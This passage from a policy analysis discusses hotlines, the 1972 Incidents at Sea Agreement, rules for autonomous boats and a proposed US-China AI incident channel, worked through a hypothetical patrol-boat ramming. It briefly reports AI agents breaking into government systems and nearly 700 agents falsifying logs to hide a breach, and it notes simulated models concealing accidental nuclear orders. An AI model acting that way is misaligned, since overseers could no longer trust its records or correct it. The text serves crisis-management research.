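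Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns but not the time to think during each one. They test how a model behaves when it is about to lose, rather than how a minister behaves with six minutes to decide. The CSIS and Hoover games could not test whether restraint works, because their scripts set the rival's next move regardless of what the players had done.

An experiment based on the patrol-boat case would fill several of these gaps. Teams of officials would play State B after the ramming. Each team would receive State A's denial, either alone or with a tamper-evident log, and would have either five or forty minutes to respond. If the log cut the share of teams that retaliated from 50 to 30 per cent, researchers would need about 93 teams with the log and 93 without it to detect the change reliably, compared with the 48 teams in the whole Hoover game.

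Language models could play the same scenario thousands of times, which Payne considers one of their main attractions as a research tool, provided that researchers first check them against known patterns of human reasoning. Researchers could use the results to choose which versions of a scenario to run with human teams, which are scarce. But they could easily miss versions that mainly affect people. For example, adding photographs of the three dead coastguards to the briefing might change a cabinet's decision but not a model's answer.

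## Hotlines, notification and rules for encounters

In Payne's simulated crises, the models whose nuclear orders went wrong by accident never told the other side. Real governments have sometimes promised to report such accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any nuclear accident that might start a war. They had already set up a hotline between their leaders in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Diplomats call such steps confidence-building measures, because they make a rival's conduct easier to read without limiting its weapons. The one closest to the patrol-boat case concerns ships.

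### The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other and their aircraft made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The US Navy secretary, John Warner, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

Most of it consists of rules of conduct, which the Federation of American Scientists summarises. Captains must avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and not manoeuvre in crowded sea lanes. Ships that shadow the other fleet must not embarrass or endanger it. Neither side may simulate an attack on the other's ships, shine lights on their bridges or perform aerobatics over them. Ships signal their movements with the international code, and each side normally gives three to five days' notice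 of anything that could endanger shipping or aircraft.

After a collision, each navy informs the other through the rival's naval attaché in its own capital. Delegations from the two navies also meet every year to review the past year's incidents.

The agreement sets no minimum distances. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed limits on how close ships and aircraft could come, but the US Navy insisted on general rules, and Moscow gave way on the promise that the two sides could return to the question, which they never settled. In 2016 a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was still complaining about the lack of fixed limits, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The article suggests that fixed distances may now make sense, since radar and satellite positioning make them easy to measure and a captain finds it hard to judge the intent behind a fast, low pass.

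Autonomous boats strengthen the old Soviet argument for fixed distances, because a human captain can work out what it means to "embarrass" another ship but a programmer needs a number. Fixed distances have a drawback too, since a boat that must keep 500 metres away can stay at 501 metres all night without breaking the rule.

The annual IncSea review went ahead even when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained of eight violations involving the *Harlan County*, an American ship watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review, due in Moscow in May. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) recounts that a Pentagon legal adviser objected, arguing that Moscow might claim the Americans had breached the agreement and that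 the review was the proper place to complain about the violations. The delegation went but refused the usual lavish entertainment, and the Soviet officers, rather hurt, kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that the agreement had worked very well, and in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. But he was praising his own service's arrangement, and the Vietnam War, which had brought the two fleets close together, had ended by then. His specific examples are better evidence that the agreement worked than the overall decline is. When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting and it stopped. The Americans also changed their procedures after the Soviets objected to the way American fighters approached their bombers.

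The agreement did not end dangerous encounters. In April 2016, Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic Sea. The two navies continued to meet. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records a review in May 2021, after the pandemic prevented one in 2020.

A later US-Soviet agreement, from 1989, covers something closer to a cyber incident. According to *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016), a side that detects harmful interference with its command networks may tell the other side's armed forces, which must then check whether their own activities are the cause and, if so, quickly stop them. Neither side has to admit or prove intent. A government that found a rival's AI agent in its military network could ask the rival to check and stop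 its activities in the same way.

### Rules for machines

In March 2023 Russian fighters dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, and one of them hit its propeller. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, the Russian manoeuvres would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Navies now use many more drones, so this gap in the agreement is large.

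Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in their 2021 paper for CNAS. It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave when they meet another country's forces. States would also share information about planned deployments in disputed areas, and their armed forces would have a way to ask each other questions, possibly including a hotline for incidents in progress. The agreement could be useful without being legally binding, but states would have to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect.

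Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. For example, an army that refuses to take prisoners soon faces enemies who fight to the death. For autonomous weapons they consider a "shoot-second" rule, under which a machine fires only after someone fires at it. If every state followed this rule, no machine would start an exchange of fire. But the rule would not have saved the three coastguards, because State A's boat never fired.

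States can verify compliance with rules for encounters by watching how a machine behaves, even though they cannot inspect its code. If a rule requires uncrewed boats to stay at least 500 metres from any crewed vessel, State B needs only a radar to see whether State A complies.

Behaviour does not show who or what is steering, so Horowitz and Scharre also suggest that machines signal their degree of autonomy with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. Such marks can be false, so they are less believable than a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. State A might mark a boat as autonomous while an officer steers it, so that a ramming looks like a fault. It might also leave an autonomous boat unmarked so that State B's captains think a determined officer is in control. Even an accurate mark can put a boat at a disadvantage, because captains who know that its software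 always gives way can force it aside. The degree of autonomy can also change during a voyage, and even operators have misunderstood which mode their own machines were in.

A signal for loss of control would be simpler. Under the international collision rules, a ship that cannot manoeuvre already shows two red lights at night, one above the other. War on the Rocks recommends that the United States and China agree on an equivalent for uncrewed craft. State A's boat could switch on its red lights whenever its steering stopped responding to its software. The lights would stay off if the software had misjudged the launch, because the steering would still be responding.

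A rule tends to collapse if it takes away what makes a weapon useful. Before the First World War, the law required warships to protect the crews of the merchant ships they attacked. Submarines could do that only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A 500-metre rule might suit a navy that uses autonomous boats to watch an area, but a navy that uses them to push rivals out would have good reason to break it.

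China and the United States signed agreements on encounters between their forces in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous incidents continued. China and India had agreements about their disputed border, and their troops still fought there in 2020, though both sides generally avoided using firearms, in line with the agreements. Horowitz and Scharre think this restraint probably reduced the number of deaths.

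### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The AI incident channel grew out of a meeting in New York before the September 2026 summit, where American officials proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Treasury Secretary Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency". The official texts, as ChinaTechNews quotes them, are very short.

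| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference hardly matters if both terms refer to the same technology, but it would matter if an official read "super intelligence" literally, because a patrol boat's steering program is not superintelligent.

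Neither text defines an incident or gives a date for the channel to open. The texts also don't specify which officials will answer, what they must report and how quickly, or whether companies must report anything to their governments. VOA asked specialists what might trigger a notification. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, expects one trigger to be an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. Sisson distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

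Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, define an incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. They would not use the channel for clearly hostile acts by a state. The table applies this definition and exclusion to three cases.

| Trigger | The patrol-boat ramming | An OpenAI-style breach of a Chinese government portal | The false report about the Chinese ship |
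|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo: an agent breaks into online systems | No | Yes | No |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Yes | Only if the harm was serious | No, since nobody boarded |
| Sisson: research accidents or deliberate AI attacks | Only if State A ordered it | Probably, as a research accident | No |
| Elmgren and Koh: danger that needs a large-scale response | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

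None of the triggers clearly covers the false report, although it brought American forces closer to a clash with China than any other known AI error. Washington would also have been reluctant to report such an embarrassing mistake.

The specialists had expected the next round of the dialogue around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, in The Straits Times, reports that the two leaders met there for an hour on 19 November, amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. They agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations, but the White House had issued no account of the meeting by the next day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). The agreement on military AI that Bessent described to CNBC, as reported by AsiaOne, did not settle who would answer the incident channel or what would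 count as an incident.

### Companies, civilians and soldiers

Triolo argues that both countries first need rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and only then a threshold for notifying each other, because a government cannot notify a rival of an incident it does not know about. The Medicare breach, which OpenAI took 83 days to report to the Australian authorities, supports his argument. A hotline between Washington and Canberra could not have shortened that delay unless OpenAI had also been required to tell Washington.

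Company records may be unreliable. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face breach and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A reporting rule should therefore require companies to keep their logs where the agents cannot change them.

The threshold for notifying a rival government is hard to set. Suppose one country's AI companies record 5,000 cases a year in which an agent goes somewhere it should not, and ten of these could look like an attack to the other government. If officials report every case, the other side's duty desk receives about fourteen notices a day, of which one in 500 matters, and its staff will soon stop reading them carefully. If officials report only the 100 most worrying cases, and these include eight of the ten, the desk receives about two notices a week, of which one in twelve or thirteen matters, but two dangerous cases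 go unreported.

Elmgren and Koh disagree with Triolo about the order of work. They accept that weak domestic reporting could cause confusion, but argue that AI risks are growing too fast for the two governments to wait. Both sides are partly right. Governments depend on company reporting to learn of incidents that begin inside companies, but a navy knows when one of its own boats is in a collision. The two governments could open the channel for military accidents now and add commercial ones as reporting rules come into force.

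Proposals differ on who should run the hotline. Jiang Tianjiao's would link the two armed forces. Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies in charge, because Beijing has often cut military contacts during political quarrels. They suggest that the State Department run the American side, with technical help from the government's centre for AI standards. The department already runs the American end of the nuclear notification centres set up with Moscow. They suggest the Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI, for the Chinese side. Godek and Elmgren would leave military AI accidents in the physical world to existing defence channels.

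Each proposal suits a different event, because a foreign ministry cannot stop a patrol boat and a naval duty officer cannot explain what a company's agent was doing in a ministry's network. But if incidents had to be sorted between the two lines by cause, State B would have to know why its launch sank before it could choose which line to call. A better rule would let either line accept any first notice and pass it on.

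### Unanswered calls and other objections

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused. China's defence ministry said that the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for military talks. American officials say China is also reluctant to use crisis hotlines because they might make American ships and aircraft bolder near its coast, and that Chinese officials compare the hotlines to seat belts for speeding drivers.

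Elmgren and Koh write that earlier American calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after NATO bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate line between the defence ministries require 48 hours' notice, far longer than the forty minutes in which State A's headquarters is still looking for a cause.

The two Chinese explanations call for different remedies. If refusing a call expresses displeasure, a government has less reason to refuse calls between duty officers, who report facts and do not discuss policy. If Beijing thinks that hotlines encourage risk-taking, only a change in how American forces operate is likely to persuade it. Elmgren and Koh hope that an AI hotline will be easier, because both governments fear losing control of AI. They also want the two sides to use the line for routine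 exchanges, so that answering becomes a habit. The United States has also sought to limit contacts. The US Navy wanted to put off the annual review in 1980, and Congress restricted military cooperation with Moscow after Russia seized Crimea.

A government could also send a false notice. State A could ram the launch on purpose, immediately report a malfunction and use the lull that followed to move more boats in. A notice would therefore be more credible if the sender also restricted its own forces. A third party might forge a notice, so the two governments would need to arrange digital signatures and call-backs beforehand.

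Honest notices can also harm the sender because, like the boat's log, they may reveal weaknesses to a rival. Triolo thinks whether the channel survives tense periods will depend on how well it protects such information. Elmgren and Koh propose confining the channel to facts about the event and keeping attribution and intelligence out of it. State A could then report a collision, where it happened and that the boat had stopped, without revealing how the sensors work.

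Kahl observes that outsiders can hardly tell a drone that runs AI from one that does not. This creates a different problem, because a channel for "AI incidents" depends on someone knowing that AI was involved, and often only the operator does. State A could leave an AI incident unreported or describe it as an ordinary engine failure, and State B could not prove that it had done so. Triggers that both sides can see, such as an uncrewed vessel touching a crewed one, would avoid much of this problem because they do not depend on what software was steering.

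*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) argues that critics who fault the channel for having no enforcement or verification are judging it by the wrong standard. Lonergan sees it as a voluntary confidence-building measure, meant to make each side's conduct less opaque and so reduce the risk of inadvertent or accidental escalation. In her view it is not arms control, and it would not restrain AI development or change the balance of power between the two countries.

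This answers the objection about enforcement, since the 1972 agreement had no means of enforcement either. It does not answer the objection about unanswered calls, because a channel cannot work if nobody picks up. Confidence-building measures that work in quiet times may also fail in a crisis, as scenario exercises reported in War on the Rocks suggest for uncrewed systems. The case for the channel is strongest for incidents in quiet times, when neither government wants a quarrel and a quick explanation might prevent one.

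### The patrol boat, minute by minute

Suppose State A and State B had agreed on a procedure before the ramming. The version below is invented but uses elements of the agreements and proposals above. The boat hits the launch at 23.10.

| Time | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 23.10 | The boat reports an impact and stops | A second launch reports the sinking and starts the rescue |
| 23.15 | The fleet's duty officer calls State B's coastguard | The coastguard's duty officer calls if State A has not |
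| 23.20 | Every uncrewed boat within ten nautical miles stops | Crews hold fire on any uncrewed boat that is not moving |
| 23.35 | Second call, with or without news | Reports casualties and what the rescue needs |
| 23.40 | Sends the last hash of the boat's log | Sends a hash of its radar recording |
| 23.50 | Gives a first technical account, marked provisional | Passes it to ministers with the radar track |
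| Noon | Gives the log and the supervisors' instructions to a neutral inspector | Gives the inspector its radar recording and the survivors' statements |
| Two days later | Answers State B's written questions | May ask for a meeting within another two days |
| Thirty days later | Receives the inspector's findings | Receives the same findings |

The duty officers make the first call because they are awake and can reach the vessels. They need authority to do so without asking a minister. Their first message has to be true whatever the cause turns out to be. State A's officer might read out the following:

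> One of our uncrewed patrol boats has hit one of your launches. We do not yet know why. We have ordered the boat to stop, and we are stopping our other uncrewed boats nearby. Tell us what help your rescue needs. We will call again at 23.35, whether or not we know more.

The message contains no denial, so State A will not have to defend one later. The promised time for the next call gives State B's leaders a reason to wait. Under the procedure, the message reaches State B's prime minister together with the coastguard commander's request for permission to fire. The prime minister can tell the commander to hold fire as long as the boats stay where they are.

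The distance is ten nautical miles because a boat at 30 knots needs twenty minutes to cover it, so no boat outside the circle at 23.15 could reach the rescue before the second call. State A must also switch off the program that sends boats to fill gaps in the patrol pattern. It must block software updates to all boats of that type, because an update could replace the version that engineers need to test. Neither side may board or tow the boat until the inspector arrives.

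If an intruder has seized the controls, the boat may ignore the order to stop. State A should then tell State B at once and give it permission to disable the boat. An attacker would be unlikely to give that permission, and State A loses only a machine. State B might sink the boat with its log aboard, so the boat should send its records ashore throughout the patrol.

Exchanging hashes at 23.40 commits both sides to their evidence before either knows what the other has. The provisional account at 23.50 is the riskiest step, because a wrong first explanation will look like a lie by morning. State A's officer should be free to say only that engineers suspect the steering software, or that they still do not know.

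The two-day deadline for written answers comes from the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Under it, a state that asks about unusual military activity must get a reply within 48 hours and can then request a meeting within another 48. Two days is far too long to wait on the first night but about right for questions about supervisors' orders. After the inspector reports, the two navies could use an annual review to discuss the remaining disputes, including whether the boats should keep a fixed distance from crewed vessels.

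An admiral who had ordered the ramming could follow the procedure until noon. He would have to freeze his own boats overnight, losing part of what he had hoped to gain, and then either hand over the records or refuse. State B would have spent those hours on the rescue instead of on a reply.

State A might also fail to answer the first call. State B's analysts, who put the chance of a deliberate ramming at 43 per cent after seeing the radar track, would then have to decide what the silence means. Suppose State A would ignore the call 80 per cent of the time if the ramming were deliberate. If it often ignores calls during quarrels, and would ignore this one 60 per cent of the time even if it were innocent, the analysts' estimate rises only to about 50 per cent. If the two coastguards have tested the line every week, and an innocent State A would miss a call only 10 per cent of the time, the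 estimate rises to about 86 per cent. Regular use makes a line more likely to work but also makes silence more alarming, so the coastguards need a second line in case a storm or a cut cable takes down the first.
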